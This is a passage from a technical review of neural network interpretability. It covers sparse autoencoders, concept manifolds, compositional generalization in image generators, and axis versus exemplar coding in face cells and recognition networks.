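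The individual entries still looked meaningful. Most SAEs represented years with some entries that were active every ten years, such as on all years with the same last digit, and others that depended on the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for general readers, shows two entries from opposite ends of the temperature manifold, one labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other about extreme heat. Someone who saw only these two could easily think the model has separate concepts of cold and heat instead of a scale from one to the other.

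The days of the week are a less clear case. Their activations form a circle, which the SAEs divide by day, but the week itself has seven discrete days. A dictionary entry for Wednesday could be a slice of a continuous variable or a reasonable match for something the model treats as a category.

The researchers changed the activations to test whether position on these manifolds affects the output. For temperature, they used a prompt that gave the outdoor temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and ended with "which is". They divided the temperature scale into five to ten ranges, found the average activation for each, and placed evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages. They then shifted the layer-19 activation towards each point in turn and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. Shifts between weekdays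 and between colours also had smooth effects.

This is much stronger evidence than the shape of the activations alone, because a network that did not use the manifold would not respond in this orderly way. But the shifts changed every direction that varied appreciably with temperature, so they don't identify which of those directions the later layers use. A smooth response could also come from several overlapping detectors, such as one for "chilly" and another for "warm", with each gradually weakening as the next strengthens. And because the researchers moved along averages of activations rather than along SAE entries, the result supports the manifolds but not the dictionaries.

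### Grouping the entries again

If an SAE has split a continuous variable into pieces, a researcher may be able to put them back together. The difficulty is knowing which pieces belong together. Entries for neighbouring regions may point in quite different directions, and entries for distant regions may never be active at the same time. The researchers therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

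$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly entries $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together or apart once the model has accounted for all the others. For example, entries for cold and heat may both be more common in texts about weather, which makes them look positively related. If the dictionary also has an entry for weather, the model can attribute the positive relation to that entry and give cold and heat a negative coupling, because they rarely occur together.

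Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering negative ones, and dilution a mixture. The method groups entries with strong couplings of either sign. In the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly when 8 to 16 entries were active. In Llama, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, which nobody had specified in advance. It also found a manifold the researchers hadn't known about, representing how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

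The researchers call this grouping a workaround, because entries that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings. They compared it with other ways of grouping entries using only three entries for each of three known manifolds. The couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity both separated the manifolds clearly, but the similarity of the entries' directions did not.

Negative couplings alone can't distinguish a continuous variable from a list of categories. If every picture shows one animal, "giraffe" and "elephant" exclude each other whether or not the network has a variable for either. The number of dimensions a group of entries spans is more informative. A thousand unrelated labels could each have their own dimension in a wide enough layer, but a thousand animal entries that fit into fifty dimensions would suggest a shared set of parameters. Even then, some circuits could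 read individual animals from the same fifty dimensions, as in Bushnaq's 2025 example.

### Large in the activations, small in the computation

In Gurnee and colleagues' swaps, the part of a concept's direction that mattered most held only a small share of its variance. SAE training only weakly favors keeping such parts, because omitting a variable that accounts for 1% of the variance can add at most 1% to the reconstruction error, however much the output depends on that variable. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested how well variance reflects a variable's role by training networks in which the variables had equal roles by design.

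In their simplest experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One reported an easy feature, the value of a single input, and the other reported a hard feature, whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. In a plot of the two directions of greatest variation, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. With only those two directions kept, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance.

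They also shifted the activations along each feature's direction. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other, so the network was using both. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift. The easy feature could be read with at least 98% accuracy even from the last layer of an untrained network, so its prominence was little evidence of what training had achieved.

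The imbalance depended on things unrelated to the computation. Teaching the network the hard feature first reduced the imbalance, and rare features accounted for less variance than common ones. In transformers that answered questions about sentences, a noun's identity accounted for more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible answers. If language models behave similarly, a dictionary could make concepts look more important than attributes even when the output depends equally on both.

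Lampinen and colleagues did not train SAEs. The bias also doesn't always favour the easier feature. One type of image network learned colour faster than shape but represented shape more strongly. So researchers can't simply correct for the bias by assuming that hard features are larger than they look.

### What a description of activations is good for

Neither study of random baselines concludes that SAEs are useless. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may find meaningful computational features in trained models, but that the standard scores aren't enough to prove it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

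A description can also be useful without naming the variables the network uses. "Early spring" can correctly describe a date even if the layer represents that date as an angle, and someone who only wants to know what a text is about may prefer the label. Apollo Research considers relying on such descriptions risky even for monitoring a model, because a feature with no clean causal relationship to the model's structure can mislead the person using it. How much this matters depends on the use, since a label that is good enough for sorting texts can still lead someone to predict wrongly what the model will do when they change the corresponding entry.

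Continuous variables may also explain some of the complaints about SAEs. Pushing an activation along one entry can move it off a curved manifold, which may be why changing single entries often has little or erratic effect. Different dictionaries may disagree because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, different types of SAE trained on the same layer had directions that matched only weakly, but their entries gave very similar coordinates on a particular manifold.

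That agreement suggests that a group of entries can recover structure that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. That structure could still come from the data rather than the network's computation. Different SAEs trained on the blind network would probably all recover its parabola, even though the network never uses it. Goodfire, which is developing new methods for finding manifolds, accepts that researchers also need to know what operations the network performs on them.

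## What image generators do with combinations they never saw

Image generators are the nearest real counterpart to Bushnaq's animal-drawing network, since they also turn a short description into a picture. Researchers can use them to test his prediction about the unicorn by leaving some combinations of attributes out of the training data, while keeping each attribute value in other combinations, and then asking the trained network for a missing one. A network that draws from independent parameters should be able to draw a small blue circle once it has learned to draw large blue circles and small red ones. A network that stores whole concepts has nothing stored for the missing combination, so it should fail or draw something familiar instead.

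### A dot at a given position

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested whether a network could draw an image when given exactly the parameters it needed. The network had to draw one blurry dot at position $(x, y)$ on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and separate input neurons encoded $x$ and $y$. It was a convolutional decoder with four layers and about 315,000 weights. Such a decoder builds an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid. The training images included dots at every $x$ and every $y$, but none in a large square in the middle of the image.

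The network drew accurate dots outside the square and largely failed inside it. When asked for a dot there, it drew several, which lined up with the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. Other ways of encoding the coordinates didn't solve the problem, and networks without convolutions gave similar results. If $D(x, y)$ is the image the network draws, its output in the square was approximately

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar y) + D(\bar x, y),$$

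where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ stand for the average input codes over the training images. In effect, the network overlaid memorised images that had the right $x$ on memorised images that had the right $y$.

In this result, one of the two stipulations in Bushnaq's example holds and the other fails. The whole picture depended on two numbers, just as his animals depend on fifty, but the later layers hadn't learned the geometry that turns those numbers into a picture. The network processed the two coordinates separately and could not combine them. It also didn't behave like a list of whole concepts, which would have returned a single dot at some familiar position.

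Liang and colleagues also measured how separate the effects of $x$ and $y$ remained at each layer. In deeper layers, the effects were less separate and linear probes read the coordinates less accurately. Training penalises errors only on the training images, so it does not require the layers to keep the coordinates separate for combinations absent from those images.

The same thing happened with a single parameter. The researchers trained a network to draw one handwritten "4" at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it cross-faded the images at the two edges of the gap instead of rotating the digit.

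### Drawing each coordinate separately

The dot's formula shows what a better solution could look like. The brightness of the pixel at $(i, j)$ is

$$e^{-\frac{(i-x)^2 + (j-y)^2}{2s^2}} = e^{-\frac{(i-x)^2}{2s^2}} \times e^{-\frac{(j-y)^2}{2s^2}},$$

where $s$ sets the dot's width. The first factor is a vertical stripe $V$ at $x$, and the second is a horizontal stripe $H$ at $y$. If a network has already drawn both stripes on its grid, one neuron per pixel can finish the job by computing $\text{ReLU}(V + H - 1)$. This gives 1 where the stripes cross and roughly 0 on the rest of each stripe. The rule is the same at every pixel, so it also works in a region where the network never saw a dot.

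Liang and colleagues found two ways to make a network draw such stripes. They describe this as forcing the network to render each factor in the space of the output. One way was to change the architecture so that each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ had its own grid of trainable numbers, and to add two penalties that pushed these grids towards simple striped patterns. Without the penalties, this architecture had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on held-out ones. With both penalties, it did best on the held-out positions, even when the missing region was in a corner.

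The other way was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes when given an unseen pair of coordinates. When the training data also included a few dots outside the missing region, the network drew proper dots inside that region. Adding stripes also reduced the number of training images needed to get the position right 90% of the time. With dots alone, that number grew roughly with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many images. With stripes added, it grew in proportion to the width.

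A real network could therefore have the right scalars for a unicorn and still fail to draw one. Both of Liang and colleagues' remedies relied on knowing the factors in advance. The second also required images that show one factor by itself, but no photograph shows a tail length without an animal. The experiment used a very simple task, though, and the researchers don't claim their remedies work everywhere.

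### Small blue circles

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a description. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. They asked the models for small blue circles and tracked how the resulting images changed during training.

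At first the models generated a class they had seen in training, which Park and colleagues call *concept memorisation*. They produced small red circles if size affected the pixels more than colour did, and large blue circles if colour affected them more. With more training, their outputs shifted quite suddenly towards small blue circles.

To examine this turn, the researchers took saved copies of the model from five training runs and tried three ways of making them generate small blue circles. Ordinary prompts worked after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never in others. Adding the components for the desired attributes to the model's activations worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. So did exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data.

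The researchers also took the part of a fully trained model that processes the prompt and put it into copies of the same model saved earlier in training. If the final model could draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts, the earlier copies could now do so too, starting with those saved at about the time the other interventions began to work. The part that draws the image was therefore ready before the part that processes the prompt.

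Photographs of faces gave an even clearer case. Park and colleagues left women with hats out of the training data. After 2 million training steps, prompts for a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without hats, but from about step 500,000 onward, changing the activations produced women with hats. This is close to what Bushnaq predicted for the unicorn.

Park and colleagues' interventions rule out a separate variable for every combination, but they don't show that the model drew from continuous parameters, which is a much stronger claim. Each attribute had only two values, so a model with one variable for "woman" and another for "hat" would give the same result. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments with antonyms have shown that recognisable concepts can combine freely in a language model.

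Incomplete captions can also stop a model from learning to separate attributes. The researchers removed the word "red" from some captions for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data. As they removed the word from more captions, the triangle changed from blue to purple and finally to red. They compare this to an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Most captions don't mention that a strawberry is red, so a model has little reason to treat the colour as a separate attribute.

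### What later work has added

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the fallback without images, in networks trained to copy points. The training points formed clusters on separate axes, for example around $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the test point combined them, in this case $(1, 2)$. During training, the output of networks with several layers first moved towards the test point, then turned towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and later came back. A diffusion model's accuracy on unseen combinations also rose, fell and recovered.

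These networks had only coordinates to copy, yet they temporarily produced something close to a familiar class. So an image generator that draws a large blue circle instead of a small one may just need more training, and the mistake is weak evidence that it stores "large blue circle" as a unit.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compares design choices in models trained on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling. Success at producing new combinations was strongly associated with training on continuous quantities instead of discrete image codes, and with labels that specified all the attributes. Adding a continuous training objective to a discrete model partly restored this ability. These findings resemble Bushnaq's preference for continuous variables, but they concern what the model learns to predict. A model can predict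 continuous pixel values while using concept-level variables internally.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether models trained on scenes of simple objects could draw more objects than they had seen together in training. In the models that succeeded, the correction to each part of the noisy image depended only on a few pixels and a few of the conditions in the request. The models that failed lacked this local structure, and imposing it on one of them made that model succeed. Like the rule for crossing stripes, a local rule works in new arrangements because it never depends on the whole arrangement. But a local rule could work either from the concept "a cube here" or from the cube's size and angles.

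The tests have also grown. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) holds out 40 of 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour, and 23 of 74 combinations of facial attributes. It specifies the missing combination with a single example picture, which avoids relying on a prompt, the obstacle in the case of the women with hats.

### Doors, trees and chairs

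Other researchers have looked inside image generators for variables that stand for objects. The classic study, *GAN Dissection* by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that turns a random vector into a picture in one pass. The networks generated scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. Each unit's activity forms a coarse grid covering the whole picture, and in each layer the researchers compared these grids with the outlines of objects in the finished image.

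Some units matched objects quite well. One unit in a network that drew dining rooms was active on tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. In a network with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Units for objects and their parts were common in layers 4 to 7, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. So object variables can appear partway through drawing an image, which Bushnaq's second stipulation excludes for his own network.

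Bau and colleagues set 20 of a layer's 512 units to zero to check whether those units affected the picture. In conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units they chose. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to treat people as optional and chairs as a defining part of a conference room. A follow-up study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports that removing the tree units from church scenes left the buildings intact, and that the network filled in the walls and windows the trees had hidden.

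The researchers also switched on 20 door units, setting them to the same fixed values at different places in church scenes. On buildings, this produced doors that matched the surrounding wall in size, orientation and material. In the sky or on trees, it produced no door, and the researchers concluded that later layers can cancel an object that doesn't suit its surroundings.

The training images had no doors in the sky, and the network didn't draw one even with the door units forced on. The network could fail to draw a unicorn in the same way if later layers suppressed a horn on a horse's head. However, the intervention changed only 20 units at one point of the grid, and the other 492 still had values typical of sky or leaves, so a more thorough change might have worked.

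These results are good evidence for concept-level variables, because the same units controlled doors with many different appearances, while the surroundings determined the details. But they don't rule out generative parameters, because twenty units can encode much more than whether a door is present, and the researchers set all of them to fixed values instead of varying each one to see whether it changed, say, the door's width.

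### Sparse dictionaries in diffusion models

More recent studies have used SAEs to look for similar variables in text-to-image diffusion models. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, the model in which Fel and colleagues later varied pretzels. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 entries per block, with 160 active at each position in a 16-by-16 grid.

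Researchers tested the dictionary entries by generating images from pairs of similar prompts, such as one for a cute pig and one for a cute bunny. They removed some of the bunny's most active entries and added some of the pig's, which produced an animal with features of both. In eight of nine kinds of edit, moving dictionary entries changed the image as intended with less unwanted change than moving neurons or whole activations did. The exception was deleting an object, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the image.

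The most useful entries for changing objects and their details came from one block, and those for changing colour, material, background and style came from a later one. The pig-bunny blend is consistent with both accounts of the network, because the transferred entries could be parts of a stored pig or values of shared parameters such as ear length. Transferring whole activations was also highly effective, so much of the success didn't depend on how the dictionary divided them.

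In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) examined when such interventions work. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The active entries predicted roughly where objects would appear from the first step, when the model's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable. The average overlap between the predicted and actual outlines was about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

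The researchers then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. Separately, they tried to change the overall style, for example to a cartoon or a painting.

| Stage of generation | Confining an object to one quarter | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object appeared in the chosen quarter | The layout changed, but not in the intended style |
| Middle | The layout stayed the same, with some distortions | The style changed and the layout stayed the same |
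| Final | Only small local details changed | Only small textural details changed |

In one middle-stage attempt, the large book stayed where it was and a teacup in the target area turned into a second book. The same change can therefore affect an object's position at one stage and its identity at another. A researcher who made the change only at the end would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the entry.

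The early results also show a concept and a parameter working together. The entries for "dog" didn't contain the dog's position, which came from the model's grid, so the researchers could move the dog by activating the same entries at different points. Liang and colleagues' network received position as numbers and had to learn to turn them into a place on the grid, and it failed at this step. Stable Diffusion works on a grid of noise from the start, so its architecture already allows objects and positions to combine.

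Tinaz and colleagues named their entries mainly by comparing where each one was active with the outlines of recognised objects. This method can identify an entry for a dog but not one for the length of its tail. The interventions show that the object entries affect the picture, but the naming method was unlikely to find drawing parameters even if the model had them.

### Parameters outside their training range

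A network can also fail on something new because it learned a parameter over too narrow a range. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes and specified the shapes' attributes as exact numbers. They tested unseen values within the training range separately from values outside it.

| Attribute | Training range | Accuracy on unseen values within the range | Accuracy outside the range |
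|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | A central square 36 pixels wide | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45 to 315 degrees | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | not tested | 52.5% |

The models drew a circle of radius 12.5 correctly even though the training data contained only whole-number radii, which suggests that they treated size as continuous. They also drew circles up to radius 24 and consistently failed from radius 27. Even when they failed, their circles were closer to the requested size than the largest training circle was, so they were not simply returning the nearest familiar example.

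A network can fail this test even if it has a variable for the exact radius and its later layers read that variable. Suppose those layers need $r^2$ and approximate it with straight lines between the training radii, as ReLU neurons can. The last line runs from $19^2 = 361$ to $20^2 = 400$, rising 39 per pixel. At radius 30, that line gives $400 + 10 \times 39 = 790$ instead of 900, so the network draws a circle of radius 28.1. That circle covers 88% of the correct area, which fails the test because it required an overlap of at least 90%.

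Rotation gives the best evidence that we can infer little from a network's failures about which variables it has. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models with the same architecture and data but different random starts. Four drew arrows at every missing angle with an average error below 2 degrees. Three others failed badly near 0 degrees, the angle farthest from the training range. Yet on average the models were accurate to within about half a degree on unseen angles inside the range. Encoding the radius as a set of waves instead of a single number also reduced accuracy outside the training range, from 51.5% to 7.1%.

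Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference outside the range. For new combinations of attributes, the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images of each. Pictures of more kinds of horned and hoofed animals would therefore help a network draw unicorns more than additional pictures of the same horses would.

The held-out test is informative mainly when a network passes it. A correct drawing of an unseen combination is evidence that the network doesn't store a separate variable for each combination, although it may still have variables for concepts such as "hat". A failure could come from the prompt, the stage of training, the range of the data or the later layers' geometry. Researchers usually don't know which combinations were in a commercial image generator's training data, so a correct drawing might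 reproduce a combination the generator was trained on. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained text-to-image models, and none drew objects at the requested size. Those failures don't show whether the models lack a variable for size or just can't set it from a prompt.

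## Whether the task decides the answer

An image generator has to output a brightness for every pixel, and even a small change in an animal's size alters many of those values. A recognition network only has to pick a name from a fixed list, and the correct name for a giraffe is the same when it is further away. We might therefore expect generators to compute with continuous parameters and recognition networks to compute with concepts.

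But reporting a quantity constrains a network more than naming categories does, because the network has to preserve the quantity's gradations all the way to the output. A network that names categories only has to separate them by its last step, and everything before that step could be continuous.

### Networks trained with and without labels

*Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024) states two hypotheses close to the ones in this report. The category-performance driven hypothesis is that a network arranges its activations so that categories are easy to separate. The latent organization driven hypothesis is that it arranges them by underlying properties of the images, such as an object's size or angle.

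The study compared ten versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the same large collection of photographs. Three learned from category labels, and the other seven were unsupervised. Most unsupervised methods of this kind train a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same photograph. The test images showed 64 three-dimensional objects from eight broad categories against various backgrounds. Each object varied in size, horizontal and vertical position, and rotation about three axes.

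The activations for all images of one category form a cloud. The first measure, *manifold capacity*, describes how efficiently a linear readout can separate such clouds. It lies between 0 and 2 and is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D},$$

where $R$ is the cloud's radius and $D$ the number of dimensions it spreads over. A cloud with a radius of 1 in ten dimensions has a capacity of 0.2, and halving the radius raises this to 0.5.

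The second measure, *alignment*, compares the directions in which two clouds spread. If enlarging a bear moves the activation in the same direction as enlarging an apple, one readout direction can measure size for both, as in Bushnaq's animal-drawing network. Otherwise, later layers need a separate size readout for each category.

In the later layers, the networks trained with labels had smaller clouds and higher capacity, while the unsupervised networks had better-aligned clouds. The difference in alignment disappeared when the researchers shuffled images between categories. Alignment also seemed useful, because a linear readout of a viewing parameter fitted to images of one object worked better on another object when the two objects' clouds were well aligned. However, one of the researchers' four predictions about alignment and readout error failed.

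Training on names therefore pushes a network towards organisation by category, but the supervised and unsupervised networks differ only in degree. The comparison also doesn't quite address the question, because the unsupervised networks didn't have to output anything graded. Many unsupervised methods use different crops of a photograph as the altered copies, which if anything discourages a network from keeping an object's exact size and position. And both measures describe what a readout could do with the activations rather than what the later layers do.

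Kuoch and colleagues also analysed recordings from macaques that saw the same images, using two areas of the visual system, V4 and the later inferotemporal cortex (IT). From V4 to IT the clouds shrank and capacity rose, as they did across the layers of the networks. But the values in IT were closer to those of the unsupervised networks, as were the relative positions and orientations of the clouds. This suggests that an animal can recognise objects well without compressing each category as much as a network trained only to name them, though the researchers warn that it doesn't show that the brain learns without labels.

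### How a threshold stretches distances

Measures of whole clouds don't show where a continuous variable becomes a category. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) looked for this change by measuring how much each layer stretches small differences between inputs (*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*).

For example, let a neuron read an animal's height $x$ in metres and compute $h = \tanh(5(x-3))$, a smooth step from −1 to 1 with its middle at 3 metres. For animals of 2.95 and 3.05 metres, the neuron's values differ by 0.49. For animals of 3.95 and 4.05 metres, they differ by about 0.0001, although the difference in height is the same. The measure is the squared slope,

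$$g(x) = \left(\frac{dh}{dx}\right)^2,$$

which is 25 at 3 metres and less than a millionth at 4 metres. A sharp peak with almost nothing on either side means that the layer has turned height into something close to a yes-or-no variable, "taller than 3 metres". For a layer with several neurons, $g$ is the sum of their squared slopes. With several input variables it becomes a matrix, the *pullback metric*, which also records whether changes in two variables move the activation in similar directions.

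A graded output requires something different from the neuron in this example. To recover heights around 4 metres from it, a later layer would need a weight of about 1,100, which would amplify any noise by the same factor. A network that has to output heights would work better without the threshold, or with a second neuron that has none.

In the experiments, the network received two angles, each as a sine and a cosine. In one task, it had to decide whether exactly one angle lay in the upper half of its circle. The answer depends only on the signs of the two sines, and the trained weights on the cosines were close to zero. The hidden layer stretched distances near the boundaries between the half-circles and compressed them elsewhere. The output layer stretched distances where the correct answer changes. Brandon and colleagues conclude that such networks first discretise the continuous inputs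 and then apply logic to the results.

Ignoring the cosine would by itself cause some of the stretching, since a sine changes fastest where it crosses zero. But the hidden layer showed the same pattern when the inputs lay on a flat plane, so the geometry of circles can't fully explain the stretching.

Other results from the same networks show that the task alone doesn't determine the internal variables. A network with two hidden layers discretised the angles in the first, while a network with one hidden layer did the discretising and the logic in a single step and performed about equally well. The starting weights also made a difference, even when the task was the same. Networks that started from small weights learned to use only the relevant inputs, and they gave correct answers in a region of angles missing from their training data. Networks that started from large weights kept random mixtures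 of all the inputs and failed in that region.

When the researchers added random errors to the angles during training, the output changed more gradually across each boundary and closely followed the correct probability. A network with a yes-or-no task can thus have a variable with many intermediate values, but these values represent its confidence and do not distinguish between angles far from the boundary.

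These networks were tiny. Every task was a logical function of yes-or-no variables, so a discrete step had to occur somewhere. Brandon and colleagues did not train a network to output an angle for comparison.

### Testing for an axis or a stored example

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar question for decades. Some neurons in macaque IT, called *face cells*, respond more to faces than to other objects. A face cell might store an example of a particular face and respond less the more a new face differs from it, or it might measure faces along one axis, such as from narrow to wide. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) found a way to distinguish these possibilities.

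They first built a space of faces with known coordinates. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographed faces and used principal component analysis to extract 25 dimensions of shape, which describe the positions of the landmarks. After warping every face to the same shape, they extracted 25 dimensions of appearance, such as skin tone. Any point in this 50-dimensional space corresponds to a realistic face. They showed two monkeys 2,000 random faces from the space and recorded from 205 cells.

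If $f$ is the vector of a face's fifty coordinates, the two models are

$$\text{axis: } r = c \cdot f + c_0, \qquad \text{exemplar: } r = \phi(\lVert f - e \rVert),$$

where $r$ is the cell's response, $c$ its preferred axis, $e$ the stored face, and $\phi$ a decreasing function. In two dimensions, take an axis cell with $c = (1, 0)$ and an exemplar cell with $e = (2, 0)$. Changing the face from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$ leaves the axis cell's response the same, because the change is perpendicular to its axis. The exemplar cell's response falls, because the face is now 3 units from the stored one. A steady rise along the preferred axis wouldn't distinguish the models, since a cell that stores an extreme face would show that too.

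Chang and Tsao estimated each cell's axis by averaging the faces shown, weighted by the cell's responses. Responses were almost flat in directions perpendicular to the axis, while those of simulated exemplar cells with matching noise clearly fell. For 22 cells, they then generated new faces during the recording, tailored to each cell's axis. Responses varied only 8.5% as much in the perpendicular direction as along the axis. In a subset of 32 cells, the axis model explained 57% of the variance in responses and the exemplar model 42%. Noise limited any model to about 71%.

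Some cells that had looked like detectors for individuals, because they responded to only a few faces, often responded to faces that didn't resemble each other. These faces had similar positions on the cell's axis and differed in directions that didn't affect its response. Researchers usually label SAE entries by the few inputs that activate them most, so an apparent detector in a network could also be the high end of an axis.

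### A network that names people

Chang and Tsao repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network trained to recognise 500 people from different angles. The network named the person by comparing the 500 units in its final layer. The axis model explained 80% of the variance in these units' responses, compared with 67.5% for the exemplar model, even though this kind of task should be the most likely to produce stored examples.

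Comparing the units' scores can still turn axes into categories. A common method is the softmax, which divides $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a unit's score, by the sum of $e^{s}$ over all units. Suppose four units have the axes $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. For a face at $(3, 0)$, the first unit's score is 3 and its share after the softmax is 0.91. Moving the face to $(3, 4)$ or $(3, -4)$ doesn't change that score, but it raises another unit's score to 4, which lowers the first unit's share to 0.27. The share therefore falls as the face moves perpendicular to the unit's axis, as an exemplar cell's response would. Chang and Tsao call this conversion trivial and were surprised to find no sign of it in the face cells. They suggest that the brain measures faces in one area and identifies them in another.

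They also ran simulations to see why a visual system might measure first. In spaces of a few dimensions, units that measured distance to stored faces were better than axis units at identifying one face out of 200. Above six dimensions, the two did about equally well. With only ten units, or with a lot of noise, the axis units were better above three dimensions. The donkey in the earlier example of party emblems was hard to pick out partly because that example had only two dimensions.

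### Later challenges to the face code

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object that the rival theory was a straw man. Researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode faces jointly, and Rossion and Taubert say nobody had seriously defended the idea of one cell per face. If they are right, the finding is less novel, but the measured flatness is unaffected.

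*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* points out another limitation: the original tests used only unfamiliar faces. A brain is unlikely to have a stored identity for an individual it has never encountered. There is evidence for stored identities outside IT. Cao and colleagues (2025) contrast the axis code with an exemplar-based model, in which highly selective neurons respond to one identity however it looks. Chang and Tsao themselves mention cells in the human hippocampus that respond to pictures of one actress and also to her written name, and an axis of facial appearance could not explain the response to the name.

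The face space may be too narrow. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues found that face cells also respond in a graded way to other objects, and that these responses give information about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces don't.

The most recent challenge to the idea that each cell has one fixed axis comes from *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026). They recorded face cells while monkeys saw more than a thousand faces and a similar number of other objects. For the first 100 milliseconds or so, a cell used about the same axis for both, pointing from objects towards faces, which suits face detection. Then, for faces only, the axis changed within 20 milliseconds. In 62% of cells in one face area, it reversed along the two main dimensions, and cells became sensitive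 to finer facial features. Decoders that reconstructed faces from the early responses failed completely on the later ones, and vice versa.

An axis still described the cells' responses at each moment, so these results are no reason to return to the exemplar model. But a category appears to control which axis the cells use. Pictures of bodies without faces didn't trigger the change of axis, even though they sometimes activated the cells more strongly than faces did. Something like a concept-level variable for "face" may therefore determine when the cells begin to encode the parameters that distinguish individuals.

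### Applying the test to a network unit

The same test works for a unit or readout direction in an artificial network, but the researcher has to vary properties of the input rather than the activations. For example, the researcher can render animals with chosen sizes, neck lengths and fur, then find which combination of these properties the readout varies with. In activation space, every readout direction passes the axis test by definition, because changes perpendicular to it don't affect the readout. Shi and colleagues note something similar about AlexNet, an early image network whose features they used as coordinates. Units from the layer that supplied those features had single axes by construction.

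To show that a unit encodes a continuous parameter, we have to check how its response changes along the axis, as well as whether it stays flat in the perpendicular directions. A unit with a sharp threshold on height is also insensitive to fur, but it doesn't encode height continuously.

| Response along the preferred axis | Response in perpendicular directions | What the unit resembles |
|---|---|---|
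| Changes gradually | Flat | A continuous parameter, or a mixture of several |
| Jumps at one point | Flat | A two-way category, such as "tall" |
| Rises to a peak and falls | Falls | A particular kind of thing, such as "giraffe" |

The result depends on the chosen coordinates. When Chang and Tsao replaced their shape and appearance dimensions with components computed directly from pixels, the axis model explained only about 30% of the variance. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres also changes which directions are perpendicular, so the properties need a common scale. They should also vary independently in the test images. For many of a language model's variables, nobody knows what the coordinates would be.

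Units could respond along axes without sharing a small set of them. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* suggests that many cells in V4 also respond along axes, which run between very different natural images, but it leaves open whether those axes reduce to a small shared set. Without such a set, a network could consist entirely of graded readouts and still lack the few parameters that Bushnaq expected.

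### Models with many tasks

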